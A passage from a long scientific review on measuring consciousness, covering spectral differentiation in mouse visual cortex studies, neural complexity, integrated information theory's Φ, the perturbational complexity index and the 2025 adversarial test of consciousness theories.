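| 2 | 1000 | 1, 1, 1 | 1000 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1000 | 1, 1, 1 | 1100 | 4, 2, 0 |

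The regular neuron's states are identical, so its differentiation is 0. The irregular neuron's states are 1.7, 3.3 and 4.5 apart, so its differentiation is 3.3. The measure doesn't capture the exact time of a spike within a state, because 0100 has the same spectrum as 1000.

Noise can also raise the score. Mayner and colleagues simulated random noise with the same underlying spectrum in every state, and its differentiation was above zero because a short sample gives only a rough estimate of the spectrum.

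The raw score depends on how many neurons the researchers happen to record. Two neurons with identical activity are √2 times as far apart as one, so both studies divide by the square root of the number of neurons, N. Gandhi and colleagues also correct for firing rate and for state length, S. Doubling every firing rate quadruples the power and therefore the distances, and longer states have more power because they contain more samples. Their full formula is

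differentiation = (median distance, after dividing firing rates by their mean) / (√N × S²)

The mean in this formula is the population's average over the whole recording. Dividing by it makes areas with different firing rates easier to compare, but doesn't correct for differences in firing between stimuli. If a natural film makes the same neurons fire more than a grating does, the film can score higher for that reason alone.

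### Natural and scrambled films

Mayner and colleagues imaged the primary visual cortex (V1) and four higher visual areas (LM, AL, PM and AM) in nine mice. They recorded from layer 2/3, near the surface, and from the deeper layers 4 and 5. The mice could run on a disk while they watched twelve 30-second films, ten times each. The researchers mainly compared responses to two natural films with responses to three phase-scrambled versions of them, which had nearly the same spectrum but no recognisable shapes. One natural film was a montage that included a snake, a cat and other mice, and the other showed a journey through undergrowth from a mouse's viewpoint.

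Each state lasted one second, so each viewing gave 30 states. The table shows the number of sessions in which the natural films evoked significantly higher differentiation. The total number of cells recorded is in brackets and comes from Mayner's 2023 dissertation, *Integrated Information Theory*.

| Layer | V1 | LM | AL | PM | AM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 of 3 (451) | 1 of 3 (353) | 3 of 3 (336) | 0 of 3 (259) | 3 of 3 (284) |
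| 4 | 0 of 3 (649) | 1 of 3 (456) | 0 of 3 (479) | 0 of 3 (135) | 0 of 3 (62) |
| 5 | 0 of 3 (126) | 0 of 3 (185) | 0 of 2 (86) | 0 of 3 (76) | 0 of 3 (81) |

The effect was consistent only in layer 2/3 of AL and AM. Elsewhere, it was significant in three of 38 sessions, when about two would be expected by chance. The researchers excluded a 45th session because of a technical fault.

The researchers could have missed an effect in layer 5, and in layer 4 of AM, because they recorded few cells there. That can't explain why they found no effect in layer 4 of AL, where they recorded more cells than in layer 2/3. But they recorded each layer in a different group of three mice, bred so that the fluorescent protein appeared mainly in that layer. The six positive sessions in AL and AM therefore came from no more than three animals, and a difference between the groups of mice could be mistaken for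 a difference between layers.

Mayner and colleagues corrected for the number of cells but not for how active the cells were. They estimate that about 59% of the difference arose because natural films evoked larger responses. The rest did not depend on average response size, so the natural films seem to have made activity more varied as well as stronger.

They also checked whether the neurons' differentiation simply reflected the variety in the films. They blurred the films to match the coarse vision of mice, then measured spectral differentiation with each pixel treated as a neuron. Across all twelve films, the differentiation of the pixels correlated with that of the neurons in layer 2/3 of AL and AM (r = 0.75), but mostly because of a single film of noise. Without that film, the correlation was weak and not significant (r = 0.26). The blurring makes this a better control than the unblurred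 comparison in the human fMRI study. With only eleven films left, however, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Even if the neurons do not track how varied the pixels are, they may respond to edges and textures without supporting experience. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* uses a similar contrast, between natural textures and noise with a matching spectrum, to study how neurons in the early visual cortex respond to image structure. Mayner and colleagues' result could reflect the same kind of sensitivity to image structure.

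### Differentiation and decoding

Mayner and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from neural activity whether a mouse was watching a natural or a scrambled film. It performed well in most areas and layers, including those where the two kinds of film evoked similar differentiation.

The two results are compatible because decoding depends on differences between responses to the two kinds of film, whereas differentiation depends on how much the response varies during one film. Suppose a neuron fires at even intervals, five times a second during every natural film and ten times a second during every scrambled one. A classifier could identify the kind of film perfectly, but the neuron's differentiation would be zero for both.

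This contrast matters because an experimenter can read information from neurons even if the rest of the brain never uses it. Mayner and colleagues argue that differentiation is a better guide to perception because it does not depend on labels for the stimuli, and because a brain is unlikely to spend energy on varied activity that serves no purpose.

The argument about energy is weak because varied activity could help control movement or adjust the pupils without contributing to experience. The measure also depends on the experimenter's choices, such as which neurons to record and how long a state should last. Differentiation distinguished layer 2/3 of AL and AM where decoding did not, but a more selective measure is not necessarily more accurate. To show that it identifies the right neurons, researchers would need independent evidence about which ones support perception.

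### A wider survey gives a different map

Gandhi and colleagues' recordings from 58 mice covered six areas of the visual cortex, the visual thalamus and, as a control, the hippocampus. The researchers used 300-millisecond states and compared ten at a time.

They ranked the stimuli by how meaningful each would probably be to a mouse, from a grey screen (the lowest) through flashes and small patches, films with shuffled frames, and gratings (patterns of stripes) to natural films. At this timescale, the pixels varied most for gratings, but natural films evoked the most differentiated activity in most visual areas and in the visual cortex as a whole.

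The hippocampus had higher differentiation than any visual area, but its scores did not follow the ranking. Gandhi and colleagues therefore look at how a region's score changes between stimuli, not how high it is. This is sensible, because if they went by the height of the score, the hippocampus would seem more important for vision than the visual cortex.

The ranking is debatable. It places gratings above shuffled films, although every frame of a shuffled film is a natural image. In a few areas, a grey screen evoked more differentiated activity than flashes did, contrary to the ranking. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that flashes may constrain activity that otherwise varies freely, and they consider the result compatible with a link to perception. If results that contradict the ranking can also be compatible with the link, the ranking is not a strict test of it.

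Gandhi and colleagues' results for individual layers conflict with those of Mayner and colleagues. Gandhi and colleagues found that differentiation broadly followed the ranking in layers 4 and 5, but in layer 2/3 of the higher visual areas, natural films often evoked less differentiated activity than other stimuli. In AM as a whole, gratings evoked more differentiated activity than natural films did.

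Both sets of results could be correct, because the studies used different comparisons. Layer 2/3 neurons might respond more variably to a natural film than to its scrambled version, and more variably still to gratings. The recording methods also differ. The fluorescent signal shows bursts of spikes better than isolated ones and smooths out fast changes, whereas the electrodes in the larger study detected spikes directly.

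Each paper gives an anatomical explanation for its finding. Mayner and colleagues suggest that layer 2/3 combines incoming signals with feedback from higher areas to detect unexpected features. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that layer 2/3 mainly passes signals onwards, while layer 5 combines them with feedback. Both explanations came after the results, so neither is strong evidence for the finding it explains. Several researchers, including Mayner, Tononi and Christof Koch, worked on both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival laboratories. A direct test would be to show the same films to the same mice while recording from all the layers at once.

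### The answer depends on the timescale

Gandhi and colleagues found that the differentiation of single neurons often peaked at a particular timescale, typically between 100 and 225 milliseconds in the cortex. But the differentiation of groups of neurons kept rising as the states became shorter, down to 10 milliseconds, the shortest length tested. The data do not identify a natural timescale for measuring a population, so researchers have to choose one.

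They chose 300 milliseconds because human experiments suggest that percepts change at about that rate. When they used 30-millisecond states within a 300-millisecond window, differentiation no longer followed the ranking in any visual area and instead followed the variety of the pixels.

Gandhi and colleagues argue that this is what to expect if differentiation is linked to perception, since activity can change several times during a single percept. They chose 300 milliseconds for a reason independent of their data, so they are less likely to have picked the timescale that gave the best result. But the figure comes from people, and mice may perceive at a different rate. Slow states might also favour natural films because those films change gradually, whatever the mouse perceives. Mayner and colleagues tried several state lengths and nearly always found the effect in the same layer and areas,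 so the choice of timescale probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the studies.

### Running and arousal

In the six sessions from layer 2/3 of AL and AM, the difference between natural and scrambled films was larger when the mice ran more (r = 0.90). It also tended to be larger when their pupils were wider, a sign of arousal, but that correlation was not significant. The main result held after adjusting for both. The researchers suggest that an alert mouse may respond more strongly to the films or pay more attention to them.

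Running can also affect the score even when what the mouse sees doesn't change. In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, the average cortical firing rate rose from 3.3 spikes per second at rest to 5.0 during running. If every neuron's rate increased by that factor and nothing else changed, the distances between power spectra would be multiplied by (5.0/3.3)², or about 2.3. Dividing by the average for the whole session would not remove this difference.

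Gandhi and colleagues found that running changed the pattern of the scores as well as their size. In layer 6, differentiation fitted the ranking much better when the mice were running than when they were still. In the other layers, the differences between stimuli were less often significant during running. How much the mice ran could therefore explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

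### Detected and missed changes

Mice can't report how varied a film looks, but they can learn to respond when they notice a change. Gandhi and colleagues also analysed recordings from 24 thirsty mice that could earn water by licking a spout when a repeatedly flashed image changed. They compared the first 300 milliseconds of the recordings after changes the mice detected (hits) with the same period after changes they missed.

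Across the whole visual cortex, differentiation was higher for hits than for misses. The difference was also significant for all the higher visual areas combined, but typically not for individual areas. The researchers used similar numbers of neurons for the combined and individual areas, so the number of neurons does not explain this. They conclude that perception may be more closely related to activity across the visual cortex than to activity in any one part. However, they report no direct comparison between the whole and its parts, and a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two differ.

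The timescale is a bigger problem. The researchers shortened each state to 60 milliseconds to fit several into a 300-millisecond window. But they also say that a percept lasts about 300 milliseconds, so the window would contain roughly one percept whether or not the mouse noticed the change. The argument from the variety of experience gives no clear reason to expect more differentiation within a single percept.

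Hits also differ from misses in ways other than perception. The window was long enough to include the mouse's reaction, so some activity could come from preparing to lick. A mouse that misses a change presumably still sees the new image, and it may notice the change but not respond. Arousal may differ too. *Brain state and cortical layer-specific mechanisms underlying perception at threshold*, a study of the primate visual area V4, found that detected targets came with higher arousal and higher firing rates in every layer. In the mice, firing rates also rose on hits in several individual areas. Differentiation rose mainly in the combined areas, so it did not simply track the firing rate, but this doesn't rule out an effect of arousal or movement.

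### Newer recordings from single neurons

Cellular recordings have also helped to explain why complexity falls in sleep. *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus* analysed recordings from rats and concluded that brief silent periods fully account for the loss of complexity in deep sleep. Outside those periods, neurons fired in much the same way in sleep and waking. The hippocampus, which was the non-visual control in Gandhi and colleagues' study, showed the same pattern, so a fall in complexity during sleep is a poor guide to which neurons produce visual experience.

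People with implanted electrodes can report what they perceive, which removes the largest obstacle in the mouse studies. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* (2025) compared touches that people felt with touches of similar strength that they missed. Of 35 neurons recorded deep in the brain while people performed the task reliably, eight responded differently to felt and missed touches, and six of those fired more for the missed ones. Detecting a stimulus therefore involves more than just an increase in activity everywhere. Summing the activity of these neurons could also hide the difference, since some fired more when others fired less.

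*Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* (2025) took a similar approach to vision. A second image (a mask) followed each picture after a short delay, so people perceived some pictures and missed others. With perceived and missed trials combined, a decoder could identify the type of picture from some electrode arrays when the delay was at least 50 milliseconds, but from none when it was 16 to 32 milliseconds. The researchers also compared firing rates between perceived and missed pictures.

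Researchers could apply spectral differentiation to an experiment like this by showing a series of different pictures at a delay where people see about half of them. If a group of neurons supports visual experience, its states should be further apart across the pictures people saw than across those they missed, even with the same pictures and the same delay in both sets. Neurons that only register the stimulus should show little difference. Researchers would still have to allow for attention and arousal, and record enough neurons. Gandhi and colleagues calculated differentiation only for areas with at least ten neurons, whereas microelectrodes in people usually record a few neurons per person.

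## How do these indices relate to integrated information theory?

Giulio Tononi and other supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) have done much of the work on neural differentiation. IIT is the theory that consciousness is identical to a system's integrated cause-effect structure. Its supporters expect a conscious brain to be both integrated and differentiated, and this expectation shaped PCI and the experiments with films. But none of the indices measures Φ (phi), the theory's measure of integrated information, and rival theories lead to many of the same predictions.

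### Neural complexity

Ten years before IIT took its full form, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994), in *A measure for brain complexity*, proposed a statistic called neural complexity. They wanted it to be high when small groups of neurons behave fairly independently but the brain as a whole does not. It starts from the integration of a group of N units, which here means only statistical dependence:

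I(X) = H(X_1) + H(X_2) + … + H(X_N) − H(X)

H is entropy, so I(X) is the sum of the units' separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the whole group. It is 0 if the units are independent and rises as they become easier to predict from one another.

Neural complexity compares the integration of the whole with that of smaller groups. In the version that *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* applies to neurons in a dish, the formula is

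C(X) = (1/N) × Σ [(k − 1)/(N − 1) × I(X) − ⟨I(X_k)⟩], summed from k = 2 to N

where ⟨I(X_k)⟩ is the average integration of all groups of k units. The term before it is the integration these groups would have if integration grew steadily with group size. Complexity is high when small groups fall well short of that.

Three switches, each on half the time, are enough to show how this works:

| How the switches behave | I of all three | Average I of a pair | C |
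|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own coin toss | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| All three follow the same coin toss | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two follow coin tosses, and the third is on when exactly one of them is | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.17 |

In the last row, any two switches look unrelated, but together they determine the third. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* sets out the original formula, which uses k/N as the weight and doesn't divide by N. That formula gives the last two rows the same score in a system this small, so the contrast is clearer in the later version.

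Independent noise scores 0 on neural complexity but gets the highest possible Lempel-Ziv score. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman found high neural complexity in simulations with cortex-like connections, such as dense local links within groups of cells and two-way links between groups.

In 1998, Tononi and Edelman applied these ideas to consciousness. As Mayner recounts, they pointed out that experience is both unified and differentiated, and suggested that it is based on a changing cluster of neurons, the "dynamic core", that has both properties. They still measured both properties with statistics of observed activity, and such statistics cannot distinguish neurons that affect one another from neurons that respond to a common input.

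IIT, which Tononi set out fully in 2004, defined integration in terms of causes instead of correlations, so measuring it required intervening in the system. It also used the system's state at a particular moment instead of averages over many states. Mayner notes that, as a result, differentiation no longer appears directly in the theory's mathematics.

### What Φ requires

According to IIT, a conscious system must have cause-effect power over itself. To measure this, a researcher would put the system's units into every possible combination of states and record what happens next. The researcher would then use the results to calculate how strongly the system's present state constrains its own previous and next states. IIT calls this power intrinsic because it excludes effects on anything outside the system.

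The researcher would then divide the system into parts, cut the influence between them, and calculate how much of this power is lost. IIT uses the division that makes the least difference. If the system loses no power when divided this way, it is two or more separate things and is not conscious as a whole. Among overlapping sets of units, only the set that loses the most power under its own least disruptive division counts as conscious. IIT calls this set a complex.

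The last step is to analyze the causal structure within the complex. Any group of its units that has a cause and an effect beyond those of its parts contributes a "distinction", and overlaps between distinctions contribute "relations". In the current version of the theory, Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. Φ corresponds to the quantity of consciousness, and the structure formed by the distinctions and relations corresponds to what the experience is like.

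The mathematics of integrated information theory is still changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) redefines the information a system has about itself as the smaller of two quantities: how far the system provides its own alternatives, and how specifically it selects one of them. The paper calls the first quantity "intrinsic differentiation", but it concerns the alternatives open to a system in one state, not the variety of states the system passes through over time.

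### Silence, noise and one-way traffic

A simulation in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* shows that Φ can be high even when activity does not vary. Mayner and colleagues built a network of 13 on-off units, disconnected it from its surroundings and analysed it with every unit off. They calculated a Φ of 404, from 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations. If the network stayed in that state for a minute, a recording of it would contain only 0s and have the lowest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity.

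Silent units can contribute to Φ because Φ depends on what units would do in other circumstances. A unit that is off but could have been on still affects what its neighbours do next. In deep sleep, by contrast, OFF-periods stop neurons from passing on the effects of a pulse. The figure of 404 is only an illustration, because the researchers calculated a sample of the full structure and assumed that the network formed a complex.

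In another simulation, the researchers gave two networks the same input, and both produced exactly the same activity. One network had detectors for blocks of two or three active inputs, and the other had detectors for blocks of one or three, so a block of three triggered both. The networks' cause-effect structures still differed, because the detectors would have responded differently to other inputs. Any index based only on the recorded activity would give the two networks the same score.

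High diversity doesn't guarantee a high Φ either. Independent noise sources produce extremely varied activity, but separating them changes nothing, so the Φ of the whole set is 0.

Feedforward systems, in which signals travel only one way, are a harder case for PCI. An area with one-way connections to many others can produce a high PCI even though Φ is 0. Φ is 0 because IIT tests each direction of influence separately, and cutting the connections back to the first area removes nothing, since there are none.

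The cerebellum may be a real example of a system with rich activity and little integration. It has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but people can apparently be conscious without it. Mayner attributes this to its wiring, which consists largely of separate modules that work in parallel and pass signals forward.

PCI is still closer to Φ than the diversity of ongoing EEG is, because it involves an intervention. Mayner considers it a reasonable proxy for integrated information. But a full analysis of even 13 on-off units requires testing 8,192 states, whereas a TMS experiment stimulates only a few patches of cortex, each containing an enormous number of neurons. Calling PCI a proxy also assumes that conscious brains are not like the feedforward example, a plausible assumption for the cortex.

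### A theorem about differentiation

Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, proved that a system cannot have a high average Φ without high differentiation. They used two measures of differentiation for a system of n on-off units. D1 is the number of states the system can enter in one step, counting from every possible starting state. D2 is larger when those states are further apart:

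D2 = Σ u_i (1 − u_i)

where u_i is the probability that unit i will be on next, given random inputs. Each unit contributes most when it is equally likely to be on or off. The theorem sets a ceiling on Φ averaged over all the system's states:

average Φ ≤ (2^n − 1) × (n/2) × (n × D1/2^(n+1) + 2 × D2)

With four units, D1 can be at most 16 and D2 at most 1, which gives a ceiling of 120. If the system can enter only two states, and these differ in one unit that is equally likely to be on or off, D1 is 2, D2 is 0.25 and the ceiling falls to 22.5. Four independent noise sources have a ceiling of 120 but an actual Φ of 0.

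The ceiling is also very high compared with the values that networks actually reach. Marshall and colleagues tested the relationship in 56 simulated networks with three or four internal units each, evolved over many generations to have high Φ in their most common state. In the networks with four internal units, the median of the average Φ was 1.43, far below even the ceiling of 22.5 for a system that barely changes. The theorem therefore rules out very little at this scale. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that no system can reach the ceiling and that a better account of integration should lower it.

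The simulations are more informative than the theorem about whether differentiation is a useful guide to Φ. After adjustment for network size, average Φ rose with D1 (r = 0.67) and D2 (r = 0.45). The researchers then estimated differentiation more as a brain experiment would, by presenting stimuli to the 46 networks that received input and recording their activity. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of this activity also correlated with average Φ (r = 0.41), but accounted for only about a sixth of the variation between networks. The correlation between Φ and the variety of the stimuli was slightly negative and not significant.

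These results have limited implications for brains. The networks were integrated because the researchers had selected them for high Φ. They also knew which units belonged to the complex and counted only those, since adding unrelated units would have raised differentiation without raising Φ. Nobody knows where the complex lies in a human brain, and a scalp electrode picks up activity from both inside and outside any likely boundary.

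Measuring differentiation with stimuli also requires the system to respond to them. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a dreaming person, whose brain is integrated and active but largely cut off from sights and sounds. Films would evoke little differentiation in this person, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that Φ was low.

Marshall and colleagues justify assuming that the human cortex is integrated by pointing to its dense connections. This works reasonably well for comparisons within waking, but it is much less convincing for comparisons between waking and deep sleep, because the influence of cortical areas on one another changes while the wiring stays the same. If integration can fall without a change in anatomy, researchers cannot infer from anatomy alone that an unresponsive patient's cortex is integrated.

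The theorem also applies to the version of Φ that was current in 2016. That version favoured systems whose next state follows reliably from the present one, whereas the 2025 revision balances determinism against indeterminism. A similar link to differentiation may hold for the new version, but it would need its own proof.

### How a stimulus triggers a structure

If experience is a cause-effect structure, it is not obvious what a stimulus such as a film contributes to it. Mayner and colleagues propose that a stimulus triggers a brain state, while the brain's own connections determine what that state means. Dreaming of something and seeing it could then feel the same if both involved the same cause-effect structure.

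To separate what a stimulus triggers from what the brain produces by itself, they define a triggering coefficient for each group of units:

t = log2(p/q) / log2(1/q)

Here p is the probability of the group's current state after this stimulus, and q is the average probability of that state over all possible stimuli. If a state normally occurs 25% of the time but always occurs after a certain stimulus, t is 1. If it occurs after that stimulus half the time, t is 0.5. If the stimulus doesn't make the state more likely, t is 0.

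Mayner and colleagues multiply each distinction's integrated information by its triggering coefficient, treat relations similarly, and add up the results. The total, called perceptual richness, is the amount of experience that one stimulus triggers. For a series of stimuli, they count each distinction or relation only once. This gives perceptual differentiation, which is high if the stimuli trigger structures that are rich and different from one another.

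"Matching" is the perceptual differentiation that stimuli from an environment trigger, minus the amount that random stimuli trigger. *A complexity measure for selective matching of signals by the brain* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1996) introduced the term, for a version based on neural complexity. In the newer simulations, the researchers placed two pattern-detecting networks in two artificial environments, each rich in the patterns that one of the networks could detect. Over 32 trials of four stimuli each, both networks had higher matching in the environment that suited them. The researchers had designed the networks to suit those environments, so the result shows that the measure behaves sensibly but isn't evidence that brains work this way.

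The idea gives the film experiments a clearer theoretical purpose, because subtracting the differentiation evoked by television noise from that evoked by a film gives something like a crude estimate of matching. But experimenters measure differences between activity patterns rather than between cause-effect structures. Mayner and colleagues expect the two kinds of difference to be highly, though not perfectly, correlated as long as the system's causal structure stays the same.

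If a person stays awake during a film, their neural connections probably work in roughly the same way throughout, so different activity patterns could indicate different structures. But between two people, or between waking and sleep, the same pattern could belong to different structures. IIT therefore supports comparing responses within one waking person better than it supports using the diversity of ongoing activity to compare levels of consciousness.

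### Seen and unseen faces

In *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing the theory's claim about content. They recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain in six people with epilepsy. In the main task, they showed a face to one eye for 200 milliseconds while flashing coloured patterns to the other, which often made the face invisible. Participants then rated how clearly they had seen it. In a second task, visual noise followed a very brief picture of a face, and in a third, participants saw faces and other pictures with nothing to obscure them.

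The researchers analysed four neighbouring channels at a time. For each of the 11 possible groups of two or more channels, they calculated Φ*, the estimate of integration that Boly and colleagues had used in their fMRI study. If the theory is right, the pattern of these 11 values should change with the person's experience. For comparison, they made similar patterns from entropy and from the information that a group's recent past carries about its present, without dividing the group.

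Patterns of Φ* matched what people saw better than the other two did (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The same was true in three people when the analysis included only trials with physically identical faces, some seen and some unseen. In one person, channels over the fusiform gyrus, an area important for recognising faces, produced similar patterns in all three tasks whenever that person saw a face.

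Accuracy was no better than chance at most locations. The main analysis used the channels where Φ* had increased most after a picture appeared. That choice could have favoured Φ*, so Haun and colleagues also chose channels according to the other measures. Φ* still performed best, although accuracy was generally lower.

Of the three measures, entropy is closest to plain differentiation, so its weaker performance suggests that relations between brain areas carry information about experience that differentiation alone misses. But this result could hold even if IIT is false. Haun and colleagues suggest that calculating Φ* may help by removing noise, because it discards the part of each channel's activity that only reflects its own past. Seen and unseen faces also differ in how much attention they receive and in what people are about to report.

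The researchers say that they did not test IIT directly. Each electrode summed the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and they calculated Φ* from observed correlations instead of interventions. The study supports the narrower idea that the pattern of interaction between brain areas is a better guide to what someone sees than the variety of the activity in those areas.

### What does the success of PCI prove?

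PCI distinguishes conscious from unconscious people well, and its developers drew on ideas from IIT. That accuracy supports IIT over a rival theory only if it was less likely under the rival than under IIT. If high PCI in waking and low PCI in deep sleep had a 95% probability under one theory and a 90% probability under another, observing that result would multiply the odds of the first theory against the second by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

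Other theories also seem to predict much the same result. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network of distant brain areas, including the prefrontal cortex, amplifies the information and makes it widely available. According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness depends on signals that travel back from later sensory areas to earlier ones. A brain that could respond to a pulse only briefly and locally would have trouble doing either. OFF-periods that interrupt the exchange between areas should therefore impair consciousness according to both theories, as well as integrated information theory.

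*About the compatibility between the perturbational complexity index and the global neuronal workspace*, by Farisco and Jean-Pierre Changeux, one of the main developers of workspace theory, examines how well PCI fits that theory. Sarasso and colleagues hope that research on complexity can give supporters of different theories common evidence to discuss. The brain model in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity* produces complex responses to a pulse without any assumption about what consciousness is.

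Supporters of IIT reply that the theory's method deserves credit because it started from the unity and specificity of experience and led to a measure that worked. This is a fair point about the theory's usefulness, and a successful prediction made in advance is more impressive than an explanation offered afterwards. But the theory could still be wrong about why the measure works.

They also point to patients with severe damage to the prefrontal cortex who can follow objects with their eyes but cannot communicate. Some of these patients have PCI values close to those of healthy people. If they are vividly conscious, then consciousness needs much less of the prefrontal cortex than workspace theorists usually suppose. Such cases are useful evidence because the theories disagree about them. But PCI is part of the evidence that these patients are vividly conscious, so using their scores to decide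 between the theories is partly circular. Similar patients who can describe their experiences would be a better test.

IIT and workspace theory also disagree about whether a nearly silent cortex could support experience. Under IIT, it could if it were ready to respond, whereas workspace theory requires active sharing of information. Some experienced meditators describe a state of vivid awareness without thoughts, a sense of self or perceived objects, and recent recordings link it to widespread reductions in brain activity. A high PCI together with low ongoing activity during such a state would fit IIT well. It would not rule out workspace theory, because the pulse used to measure PCI might briefly restore the kind of activity that theory requires.

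The gap between Φ and PCI also limits how much a failure of the index could count against IIT. If a clearly conscious person had a low PCI, supporters of IIT could say that the index did not reflect the person's true Φ. They might be right, but then PCI's successes cannot be strong evidence for the theory either.

### The 2025 contest between theories

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of competing theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts and test the predictions together. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reports one such collaboration, which used fMRI, MEG and electrodes inside the skull. Awake participants looked at clearly visible pictures shown for different lengths of time.

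Neither theory passed every test. Areas towards the back of the brain carried information about the pictures, as IIT's supporters expected, but the sustained synchrony they had predicted between early and later visual areas did not appear. Prefrontal areas carried some information too, but mostly lacked the burst of activity that workspace theorists had predicted when a picture disappeared.

Both sides have since defended their theories. Workspace supporters emphasise the prefrontal response after a picture appeared. IIT supporters point out that the intracranial test of synchrony had only 12 electrodes in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They add that the data favoured the absence of synchrony by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4, which is too small to decide the issue.

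The experiment tested where and when the brain represents a visible picture. It did not measure Φ, PCI or Lempel-Ziv complexity, and it had no unconscious condition. The missing synchrony is a problem for IIT's account of what people see, but it does not make PCI less accurate at distinguishing waking from deep sleep or anaesthesia.
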